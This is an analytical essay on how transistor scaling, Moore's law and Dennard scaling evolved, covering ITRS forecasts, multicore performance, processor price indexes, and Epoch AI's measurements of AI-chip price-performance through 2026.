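In the 2015 edition of the roadmap, the contributors forecast an end to shrinking for the first time. They expected that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it economical to make transistors smaller, although they could probably still fit more on a chip by stacking them, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). The 2013 forecast was that gates would keep getting shorter until at least 2028, at least seven years longer, according to Fudzilla's *Transistors will stop shrinking in five years* (2016).

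This claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. In the same edition's chapter on shrinking, the ITRS still expected the area of a circuit to halve every two to three years. It conceded that smaller dimensions alone no longer brought the improvements they used to. It therefore set out a move to new structures, first transistors with the gate wrapped all the way around, then vertical transistors, and finally several layers of transistors on one chip.

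The forecast was wrong if read literally, because dimensions kept shrinking after 2021, but they shrank slowly. The tightest half-pitch went from about 14 nm in TSMC's 2020 process to about 12 nm in 2023, when a full generation would have taken it to 10 nm. Memory cells on processors shrank even less. In one version of its "3 nm" process, TSMC used a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as in its "5 nm" process. The contributors were right that the easy gains were running out, but they expected it to happen a little too early.

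The roadmaps also predicted new transistor structures too early. HPCwire reported that they expected transistors with wrap-around gates, and possibly vertical ones, in about 2019. Samsung started producing transistors with wrap-around gates in 2022 and TSMC in late 2025, while vertical transistors for processors remain in the laboratory. Stacking came first to flash memory, which keeps data without power. Allan's slides had scheduled it for 2014, and Samsung started mass production in 2013. Flash makers now stack more than 300 layers of cells. Processor makers mostly stack or join finished chips, because building a second layer of fast transistors on top of the first without damaging it is much harder.

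The 2015 edition was also the last. According to Semiconductor Digest, the roadmap ended because only a few companies still developed leading-edge processes, and each had its own secret roadmap and little to gain from sharing plans. But John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, wrote in the slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that the roadmap lasted 25 years and ended because it was "too hard".

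The ITRS ended more for commercial reasons than because forecasting got harder. Forecasting did get harder, but the same community continued it in the IRDS. The roadmap had lost its original purpose, which was to get dozens of chipmakers and their suppliers to aim for the same date. By 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still developing the most advanced processors, so a supplier could ask all three for their schedules.

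### Moore's law in 2026

Transistor counts stayed on trend long after clock speeds stalled. Allan's slides show the number of transistors on a processor doubling about every two years from 1970 to 2010, with no break when Dennard scaling failed. Gelsinger's 2002 forecast was still too optimistic. He predicted 10 billion transistors on a processor by 2010, the year Intel released its first processor with 2 billion.

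The best recent evidence points to a slowdown. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, built a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots the average number of transistors on a CPU, a general-purpose processor, from 1975 to 2025 next to a line that doubles every two years. The counts have fallen below the line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The team released the database on 17 November 2026, so the public can check this (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The database also covers GPUs, the highly parallel chips on which most AI runs.

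The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of a list on Wikipedia, came to a different conclusion. Transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half, but the counts vary so much that this difference could be chance (p = 0.16).

A test that can't distinguish a doubling time of 2.44 years from one of two years is too weak to rule out a large slowdown, so its result doesn't prove steady growth. Transistor counts grow 17-fold per decade at the slower rate and 32-fold at the faster one. Even a small difference in doubling time compounds. After 50 years, a chip whose transistor count doubled every two years would have about 2.7 times as many transistors as one whose count doubled every 2.12 years.

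The two analyses also count different things. Koomey averaged the CPUs of each year, whereas a list of well-known processors over-represents the largest, some of which consist of several chips joined in one package. This difference greatly affects the growth rate measured for AI hardware. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon that nearly fills the exposure field. Its 2024 successor, the B200, has 208 billion on two such pieces. The count therefore grew 2.6-fold per package in two years, which is faster than Moore's law, but only 1.3-fold per piece of silicon.

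Node names also obscure this. *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips* (Killian, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM presented a research technology for stacked transistors whose node name is below 1 nm. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nm apart, so a real feature of that size would be three or four atoms wide. The time between nodes is also getting longer, according to Hennessy's slides.

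## What happened to performance and price after the breakdown?

Clock speeds almost stopped rising after 2004, but processors kept getting faster, more efficient and cheaper per unit of work, though more slowly than before. Chipmakers used their extra transistors to add cores, and buyers with heavy workloads turned to graphics processors and other specialised chips. Users' gains came to depend on whether their work could be split into parts that run in parallel.

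### One trend broke and the others bent

Engineers usually measure a processor's speed by timing it on a fixed set of programs from SPEC, a non-profit organisation. Using SPEC's published scores, the economist Kenneth Flamm found in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) that Intel's desktop processors got about 60% faster each year from 1995 to 2000 and about 33% faster each year from 2000 to 2004. From 2005 to 2016, the rate was 17% a year for programs that mostly handle whole numbers and 25% for those that do scientific arithmetic.

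Those tests run one program at a time. Another version runs a copy of the program on every core, which suits newer chips better. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that performance on that version rose by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. On either measure, more than half of the slowdown came before clock speeds stalled. In the early 2000s designers were still raising clock speeds, but partly by having chips do less work in each cycle.

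The number of transistors per chip was still rising exponentially in 2019, according to *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), which collected the specifications of 4,031 CPUs and GPUs.

Gains in energy efficiency can be estimated from how transistors scale. Under Dennard scaling, each generation cuts the energy of one switching operation to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of its previous value. With a fixed voltage, the energy falls only to 0.7. If a generation takes two years, operations per joule double every 1.3 years under Dennard scaling and every 4 years at a fixed voltage. Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Koomey later found that the doubling time rose to a little over two and a half years after 2000. For graphics processors, Sun and colleagues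 estimated a doubling time of three to four years, which is close to the fixed-voltage figure.

| Growth per year | Before the breakdown | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest clock frequency | about 40% | 1.4% (2007–2022) |
| Speed on one program, Intel desktop chips | 58–64% (1995–2000), 33–34% (2000–2004) | 17–25% (2005–2016) |
| Speed with all cores busy, Intel desktop chips | 60% (1990–2000), 41% (2000–2004) | 29% (2004–2013) |
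| Transistors per processor | about 41% | about 41% until 2010, probably slower since |
| Computations per joule | about 55% (until 2000) | about 30%; 19–26% for graphics processors |

### Two slower cores in place of one fast one

Running a processor a little slower saves a lot of power. At 80% of its old clock frequency, a core can also manage with roughly 80% of its old voltage, as long as that is still above the minimum. Its switching power then falls to

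0.8² × 0.8 = 0.51

of what it was. Two such cores use about as much power as one fast core and together do 1.6 times as much work. Designers could no longer cut the voltage and raise the clock at once, but they could still cut both. Intel's first two-core desktop chip, the Pentium D of May 2005, ran at up to 3.2 GHz, or 84% of the speed of its fastest single-core chip.

The catch is that a program benefits only if a programmer has divided its work between the cores. A faster clock had sped up old software without anyone touching it. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued for in 1967, gives the gain from extra cores. If a share p of the running time divides evenly among n cores and the rest can't be divided at all, then

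speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n).

*Moore's Law goes Multicore*, a preliminary draft by the MIT researcher Neil Thompson, gives figures for Stata, a statistics package whose makers had rewritten it for multicore chips. On eight cores the median command ran 2.7 times as fast as on one. Logistic regression ran 6.5 times as fast, because it breaks into nearly independent calculations. ARIMA, a method for time series in which each value depends on earlier ones, ran only 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's formula converts each speedup into the share of the command that runs in parallel, and that share can be used to estimate the speedup on more cores.

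| | Measured speed-up, 8 cores | Implied parallel share | Calculated speed-up, 64 cores | Limit with unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.5 | 97% | 21 | 30 |
| Median command | 2.7 | 72% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| ARIMA | 1.2 | 19% | 1.23 | 1.24 |

These shares are approximate, since cores also lose time waiting for memory and for each other. Still, a clock eight times as fast would have made all three commands up to eight times as fast, while even unlimited cores would make the median command less than four times as fast.

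Some programs could have become slower. On the two-core chip above, with each core at 80% of the old speed, the median Stata command runs 1.25 times as fast as before, but ARIMA runs only 0.88 times as fast. A program needs a parallel share of 40% to match its old speed. Designers limited the slowdown by making each core complete more instructions per cycle, and later by letting one core speed up while the others were idle.

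Rewriting software to run in parallel was slow and expensive. Stata's parallel version came out in mid-2006, and Intel released its first tools for writing parallel programs between 2007 and 2009. The film studio DreamWorks started rewriting its animation software in 2008 and got a 70% improvement, according to Thompson's draft. Flamm cites studies in which the quality-adjusted price of packaged software fell by 6 to 20% a year, far more slowly than that of processors, so companies were replacing cheap speed gains from new processors with more expensive ones from software.

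### Which firms lost out

Thompson used the switch to multicore chips as a natural experiment. Intel had told developers in 2002 that its technology could reach 10 GHz, so few firms could have chosen their software in 2003 with multicore in mind, and those whose programs ran in parallel had that advantage by luck.

Thompson used a market research company's records of the types of software in use at 6,600 Swedish workplaces from 2001 to 2007. He asked about 300 computer scientists to rate how parallel each type was in practice, and about a fifth replied. Each workplace's score was the simple average of the ratings for its software. He then compared the growth of firms' total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour, capital and materials, before the switch (2002–2003) and after it (2005–2007).

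Firms whose software was one standard deviation more parallel gained an extra 0.75 percentage points of productivity growth per year after the switch to multicore processors. By 2007 the top third of firms were 2.5 percentage points ahead of the bottom third, and the entire gap had opened since 2005. A placebo test that set the switch in 2002 found no effect. Allowing each industry its own trend did not eliminate the effect.

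The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is harder to accept. Intel's chief executive later put the old replacement cycle for PCs at about four years, which means many office computers still had a single core in 2007. The score doesn't reflect how much a firm used each program or whether anyone had to wait for it. Accounting and antivirus software rated as fairly parallel, and it's hard to see how either could raise a company's output by much. The firms with more parallel software were also smaller on average. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a later summary of the research by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, repeats the finding that firms with ill-suited software benefited much less from later chips, but gives no number. The firms that lost out in this study missed a gain that others got, rather than becoming less productive because of multicore chips.

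### Did processor prices stop falling?

According to the official US producer price index, processor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues think the second figure is badly wrong. Their preferred index fell 46% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, about as fast as before the breakdown.

The official index uses the matched-model method, which compares the price of the same product at two dates. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300 this year and next, and next year also releases a 30% faster chip at the same price. A matched-model index shows no change, because no individual chip got cheaper. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what a given level of quality costs in each year. If buyers value chips in proportion to their speed, the hedonic index falls by 23%, because $300 now buys 1.3 times as much speed.

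The two methods agreed as long as Intel cut the price of old chips whenever better ones arrived. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its introduction, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspect either that Intel was giving big customers discounts that never reached the price list, or that few people still bought the old chips. Either way, later list prices would be misleading, so the researchers used only prices from each chip's first year.

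Flamm built his own hedonic index from Intel's list prices and got a very different result. The index fell by 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, by 14 to 37% a year over various periods up to 2010, and by just 3% a year from then until mid-2014. He also tested whether Intel had begun to discount older chips quietly after 2006, which should have lowered shop prices for those chips relative to list prices. He compared the two for 163 processors and found no such change. This is decent evidence about the prices small buyers paid, but a computer maker ordering millions of chips may pay quite different prices. His shop prices also end in January 2011, so they miss most of the years in which the indexes disagree most.

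The choice of quality measure matters more than the discounts. Byrne and colleagues ran the same regression on first-year prices twice, once with SPEC scores and once with technical characteristics such as clock frequency, number of cores and memory on the chip.

| Price change per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, quality measured by SPEC score | −42% | −46% | −42% |
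| Hedonic, quality measured by characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Clock frequency was a good proxy for speed until it stopped rising while benchmark scores kept going up. A regression that relies on clock frequency therefore shows little improvement. Flamm defends using chip characteristics, arguing that a few of them explain 99% of the variation in scores and that they also affect manufacturing cost. But people buy chips for their speed, and on that point Byrne and colleagues have the better argument.

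Still, their 42% doesn't mean what a forecaster of computing power might take it to mean. Prices that fall by 42% a year seem to imply that a dollar buys 72% more each year. A simpler calculation gives less. The list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, while performance with all cores busy rose by 29% a year after 2004, so performance per dollar grew by

1.29 ÷ 0.89 = 1.45,

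or 45% a year. With the 41% performance growth of 2000–2004 the same sum gives 58%. Much of the gap between 72% and 45% comes from the regression. In its later years, a chip that was 10% faster than another sold for 22 to 31% more, so the index counts each gain in speed as a larger gain in value. That may be right for measuring what the market thought the chips were worth, but not for counting operations per dollar. The average also owes a lot to a single year. Converting the regression's yearly estimates into percentages gives falls of 35%, 64%, 36% and 22% between 2009 and 2013.

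So the official index greatly exaggerated the slowdown, though there probably was one.

The decline in the cost of making a transistor slowed later, and for other reasons. According to figures Intel showed investors in 2012, the cost fell by about 30% a year until 2007 and by 18% a year afterwards. In 2015 Intel revised the earlier declines to only 12 to 18% a year, which removed the slowdown from its figures. Flamm traces the revision to a new definition of transistor density. Other companies complained openly that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at the 20 nm node, and Nvidia and AMD skipped that node for their graphics processors. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then stayed roughly flat for the next five years. By then three firms made most of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition may partly explain why prices stopped falling.

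### Graphics processors and other specialised chips

A graphics processor, or GPU, takes the multicore approach much further. It has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that run at a modest clock speed and apply the same instructions to different data. Designers developed it to calculate the colours of pixels, which mostly don't depend on each other. From 2007, Nvidia offered programming tools that made GPUs practical for other calculations.

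Sun and colleagues found that a GPU's peak arithmetic rate was generally about ten times a CPU's. They attribute the improvement in GPUs mainly to rising clock frequency, which tripled from about 0.6 to 1.8 GHz. GPU clocks could still rise because they had started so low. But the number of arithmetic units grew 36-fold, from 128 in Nvidia's top model of 2006 to 4,608 in its top model of 2018, so the extra units probably contributed more than the faster clock.

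Parallel hardware suits some jobs, and a chip built for a single job can do better still. Whether it's worth designing one depends on how fast general-purpose processors improve in the meantime. In an interview, Pethokoukis and Thompson (2022), in *The End of Moore’s Law and the Future of Computers*, Thompson compares the choice to buying a screwdriver now or waiting for a much better Swiss Army knife. He puts the improvement of general processors at 52% a year at its peak and 3.5% a year more recently, by one measure. Suppose a specialised chip is ten times as fast at its task. The time until an ordinary processor catches up is

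ln 10 ÷ ln 1.52 = 5.5 years at the old rate, and

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.035 = 67 years at the new one.

In the 1990s, a company that spent two or three years designing a specialised chip had little time to profit from it. By the late 2010s, Google, Amazon and Tesla were designing their own. In 2019, John Shalf of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, cited Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for neural networks, as proof that specialisation worked. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes the shift to specialised chips as a fragmentation of computing.

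Thompson worries that specialisation brings one large gain and then little more. He notes that Nvidia had reported an improvement of about 100 times, which is small compared with the gains from decades of Moore's law. At 52% a year, general processors would have improved by the same amount in 11 years.

### The dark silicon forecast

In 2011 Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* that more than half of a processor would have to stay unpowered at the 8 nm node. They expected heat, which had already stopped clock speeds from rising, to end multicore scaling as well.

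With voltage and clock speed fixed, power density rises 1.4-fold per generation, so if the power budget stays the same, the share of the chip that can run at full speed falls to 0.7 of its previous value. Over the five generations from 45 to 8 nm, this would leave 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the chip able to run at full speed.

The study's own model was more generous. It took the speed and power of future transistors either from the roadmap or from more cautious projections by Intel's Borkar, and it took its core designs from existing processors. The chip's size and power budget stayed fixed. For each of a set of parallel programs, the model used an extended form of Amdahl's law to find the number of cores that ran the program fastest. Any area left unused counted as dark, even if the reason was a lack of parallel work rather than heat. With the roadmap's transistors, the average program would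 run 7.9 times as fast by 2024, compared with 32 times if speed doubled in each of the five generations. With Borkar's, it would run 3.7 times as fast.

The forecast was fairly good for ordinary processors. It predicted a speedup of 7.9 times between 2010 and 2024, or about 16% a year. Flamm measured 17 to 25% a year for Intel's desktop chips up to 2016, though on different programs. He also observed that PCs already slowed down or idled some of their cores when a program tried to use all of them at full speed.

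But designers didn't leave half of each chip switched off. In 2020 Nvidia began selling a GPU made on Samsung's "8 nm" process, with more than 10,000 arithmetic units that can all work at once on 350 watts. Nvidia kept the whole chip on by running it at about 1.7 GHz, roughly a third of the top speed of a desktop processor of that year. Its peak arithmetic rate was about 22 times that of the company's top gaming GPU of 2010. Peak rates overstate any chip's performance in practice, and the features were larger than the name "8 nm" suggests, so conditions were easier than the study had assumed. Even so, a 22-fold gain is far larger than the 7.9-fold gain the study projected.

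Designers also filled chip space with memory, which switches rarely and stays cool, and with circuits for single tasks such as decoding video, which are off most of the time but very efficient when needed. And they raised the power budget, which the study had held constant. Sun and colleagues found that the power use of top GPUs rose from about 150 to 300 watts, and the largest AI chips now use 1,000 watts or more, often with liquid cooling.

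Sun and colleagues also noticed that GPU power density had stayed roughly level over most generations. The likelier explanation is that designers were working up to a cooling limit and adjusting clocks and idle circuits to stay within it, though Sun and colleagues concluded that Dennard scaling had held until recently. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were right about the cooling limit but underestimated how much useful work designers could get out of slow circuits given enough parallel work.

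### Climate models and neural networks

The breakdown could hold back even fields with huge computers, such as climate science. Balaji (2020), in *Climbing down Charney's ladder*, writes that arithmetic no longer gets faster, but a machine can do more of it in parallel. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. More processors can share out the cells, but the steps must run in sequence because each needs the results of the one before. A model with cells half as wide generally needs steps half as long, and so twice as many of them, which extra processors can't reduce. Balaji reports that growth in computing power at his laboratory was levelling off, and doubts that the field can go on adding detail as it had for decades.

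He notes that neural networks are ideally suited to the same hardware. Most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs almost 17 million multiplications for each item of data, and none depends on the result of another. The network can also process many items at once. Layers and training steps still have to run in order, but each step contains enough independent arithmetic to occupy thousands of processing units. Researchers who trained neural networks in the 2010s could therefore use nearly all the performance gains that chipmakers could still deliver, while an economist running ARIMA on a desktop gained little from each new core.

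## How smooth is the price-performance of AI chips today?

The price-performance of AI chips has grown quickly, but in jumps. In mid-2024 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought only about 6% more computing power than at the start of 2023. By the end of 2025 it bought 2.4 times as much as in mid-2024. A trend line through the whole period gives growth of 49% a year, but hardly any single year matched that rate.

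### The 2026 measurement

The 49% comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers took 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, they calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (units sold × performance per chip) ÷ Σ (units sold × price per chip),

where Σ means the sum over all 24 chips. Each chip therefore counts in proportion to what buyers spent on it. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by its number format, the count of bits used for each number. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score either way, so halving the bits earns nothing by itself.

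The table below applies the formula to Epoch's figures for each chip. A value of 1 equals the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q3 2023 | 11.9 | 0% | 0.87 |
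| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q3 2024 | 32.4 | 0% | 1.03 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q1 2025 | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q3 2025 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate of roughly a doubling per year as Blackwell took over. In the last quarter of 2025, growth fell to 2.5% because most buyers had already switched. The next jump should come with Rubin, Blackwell's successor. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recognised any sales from it in the quarter ending in July 2026.

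The fitted growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The central estimate also depends on the method. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, which is 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the data are flat at first and then rise sharply, so the line starts at 0.71, well below the actual 0.92. Nearly all the growth in the sample comes from one change of chip generation. The interval comes from resampling the same 12 quarters, so it can't reflect how different the next generation might be.

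Export controls contributed to the flat stretch. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US limits on chip performance, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The H20 accounted for a tenth of all spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without the H20, performance per dollar would have grown more than twice as fast up to that point, though still slowly.

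### What the formula misses

Epoch uses a single price for each chip throughout the time it is sold, except for the H100, whose price steps down from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most of these prices are estimates, since large buyers negotiate privately. Because the prices are fixed, the average rarely changes unless buyers switch chips. If sellers discounted older chips while customers waited for Blackwell, the true curve was smoother than the table suggests.

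Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch values these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. That makes them look cheap next to Nvidia's chips, whose price includes Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 in the last quarter of 2025, against 2.3 for Nvidia's best-selling chip, the GB300. Buyers spent little on such chips, so the effect on the average is modest. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the final value from 2.32 to 2.18.

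Relying on peak performance is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs of a large language model on Nvidia hardware. The chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak memory speed. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory often limits its speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For that kind of work, a measure based on peak arithmetic understates recent progress.

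### Is 49% faster than before?

Older estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives nearly the same rate. A 2022 Epoch AI analysis found doubling times of 2.07 years (40% a year) for the graphics processors used in machine learning and 2.95 years (26% a year) for the fastest ones.

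Differences in method explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's longer series covers leading data-centre chips at launch and counts each chip model once, regardless of sales. It divides the price of an eight-chip server by eight, so the price includes networking and other hardware. The new series uses the price of the chip alone and weights it by spending, so a new generation has little effect until customers buy it in bulk. Blackwell launched in March 2024 but mainly affected the average in 2025. The longer series also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index, while the new one uses consumer prices.

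Such a delay hardly changes a growth rate measured over a decade, but a rate measured over three years depends heavily on which part of the product cycle falls inside the window. If Epoch had stopped in mid-2024, it would have reported almost no improvement. The evidence for a lasting acceleration is therefore weak, especially since comparing the first and last quarters gives a growth rate of 40%, which is within the range of the older estimates.

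### From the P100 to the GB300

By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's GB300 (2025) has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 (2016) and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. The breakdown below shows where the gains came from. It combines the speeds listed by Epoch AI with Nvidia's specifications, except that the GB300's silicon area is an estimate.

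| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 25 | 130 | 5.2 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 610 | about 1,600 | 2.6 |
| Clock frequency (GHz) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle | – | – | 6.5 |
| Extra capacity for 4-bit numbers | – | – | 1.5 |
| **Performance (operations × bits)** | – | – | **about 200** |
| Price (2025 dollars) | 7,700 | 42,000 | 5.5 |
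| Power (W) | 250 | 1,400 | 5.6 |

The first five factors multiply to about 200. The factor of 6.5 is what remains of the 130-fold rise in 16-bit speed after dividing out the gains from transistors and clock speed. Most of it comes from circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which Nvidia added to its chips in 2017. An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches its inputs again for every multiplication. Multiplying two four-by-four tables takes 64 multiplications but involves only 32 inputs, so a circuit that does the whole calculation at once can read each number once and use it four times. It also needs one instruction instead of dozens. In the V100, Nvidia's first chip with these circuits, they did 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as the chip's general-purpose units.

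The last factor of 1.5 is specific to the GB300. It has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200, the previous Blackwell chip, and Nvidia added capacity only for 4-bit numbers. A customer who uses 16 bits gets slightly less performance per dollar from the newer chip. Scoring the GB300 on its 16-bit speed lowers the trend since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year. Number formats therefore affect Epoch's measure, although multiplying by the bits is supposed to prevent this.

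Split into transistors per dollar, operations per cycle per transistor and cycles per second, and counted in Epoch's units, the gain per dollar is

2.5 × 9.8 × 1.5 ≈ 37.

Transistors per dollar rose only 2.5-fold in nine years, or 10% a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given about 41% a year. The 10% figure reflects what buyers got for their money, but it understates manufacturing progress because the price also includes fast memory and a profit margin that has grown a lot since 2016. The middle factor, which depends on how designers use the transistors, accounted for most of the gain in price-performance.

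The growth rate for the same pair of chips depends heavily on which operations one counts.

| What is counted | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations on general-purpose circuits | 8.6 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 16-bit operations | 130 | 24 | 40% |
| Operations × bits | 200 | 37 | 47% |
| Operations in the chip's fastest format (16-bit, then 4-bit) | 790 | 140 | 70% |

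Few AI developers need the arithmetic in the top row, but a scientist whose programs need it would have seen almost no progress per dollar. Published figures don't always make clear which number format they use. Epoch reports that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and does 17 times as much computation per dollar. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 is 52 times as fast, which at that price is about 9 times as much computation per dollar. The figure of 17 comes from comparing 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100, so a factor of about two is due to the change of number format.

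### Which gains can continue?

Using fewer bits per number is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed, because the same wires and memory carry twice as many numbers and each multiplier can be smaller. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four. At 4 bits, chips already have to compensate by storing a scaling factor for every small block of numbers. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and Epoch sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

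Users will continue to gain speed from lower-precision number formats for some years after chipmakers have exhausted this source of improvement. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used to train 272 AI models. Each of the two common 16-bit formats took about three years to reach half of new models. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it would become standard around 2028. Training in 4 bits might follow, but rounding errors can make it unstable. A developer who could move from 16 bits to 4 on a GB300 would get up to six times the peak speed without buying new hardware. A forecast would double-count this gain if it included it both when the chip goes on sale and when developers adopt the format.

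As Thompson feared, further specialising circuits yields smaller gains. Specialisation helps by removing overhead, such as fetching instructions and moving numbers, and each round leaves less to remove. Designers can still enlarge the circuits and give them more of the chip, or build chips for a single, narrower task.

Chipmakers can keep adding silicon. Nvidia already joins two large pieces in one package and could join more. This makes the chip faster but doesn't lower the cost per operation, since two pieces cost about twice as much to make as one. In the comparison above, the area grew and the price per square millimetre also roughly doubled, from $13 to $26.

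Denser transistors can keep improving price-performance, but more slowly than they used to. Density rose 5.2-fold between the two chips, or about 19% a year, and the manufacturing record gives little reason to expect a return to the old pace. Price is the hardest factor to forecast. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70%, so strong competition could cut prices substantially without any technical progress, but only once. A shortage would push prices up.

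If 16-bit operations per dollar are to keep growing by 40% a year and density provides less than half of that growth, the rest has to come from new circuits, better packaging or lower prices. The evidence above does not show when a slowdown might come.

### Why each chip uses more power

Nvidia's leading AI chip used 250 to 300 watts in 2016, 400 in 2020, 700 in 2022 and 1,400 in 2025. This rise reflects the end of Dennard scaling. If Dennard scaling had continued, power per unit of area would have stayed at the 2016 P100's 41 watts per square centimetre, and the 2025 GB300, with 2.6 times the area, would need about 650 watts. If voltage had stayed fixed instead, the GB300's extra transistors and faster clock would have raised its power to about 2,200 watts. The actual figure lies between the two, probably because designers could still lower the voltage slightly and save power elsewhere.

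Including its memory's power, the GB300 gives off about 88 watts per square centimetre, close to the 93 that the 2001 roadmap's power limit implied for 2016. Air cooling is no longer practical at that density, so customers cool these chips with liquid.

Efficiency has improved anyway. Epoch reports that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, but it also reports that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example of a recent chip that is three times as efficient as one from four years earlier implies 32% a year. From the P100 to the GB300, efficiency at 16-bit precision rose by an average of 40% a year. The higher rate may hold for chips since 2016 and the lower one for more recent generations.

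Most price-performance series, such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, count only the purchase price and leave out electricity and cooling. The omission matters little for now. A GB300 running at full power for four years uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each costs $3,900, less than a tenth of the chip's price. Getting enough electricity is the harder problem. Work per watt and work per dollar have grown at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws roughly the same amount of power. A company that doubles its spending on chips therefore needs about twice as much power.

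### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and in 2026 rental prices rose because demand exceeded supply. Data on purchase prices can't capture this increase. Suppose the rent for an H100 goes from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour. The renter gets 20% less computing per dollar, although the chip is the same and its purchase price may not have changed. The owner paid no more for the chip, so the increase is profit.

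In a study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch estimated that the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them at a fixed model size has grown about 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough because the token counts mix large and small models, and small models, which need less compute per token, may account for much of the growth. Epoch also estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could have run a large model for all the tokens then being processed, as long as the requests were fairly short. Capacity looked tight for long requests, which are typical of AI agents that write software.

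When many new chips arrive or demand weakens, rents can fall as quickly as they rose. They reflect scarcity in a given year, so they are a poor guide to the technical trend.

### Total computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

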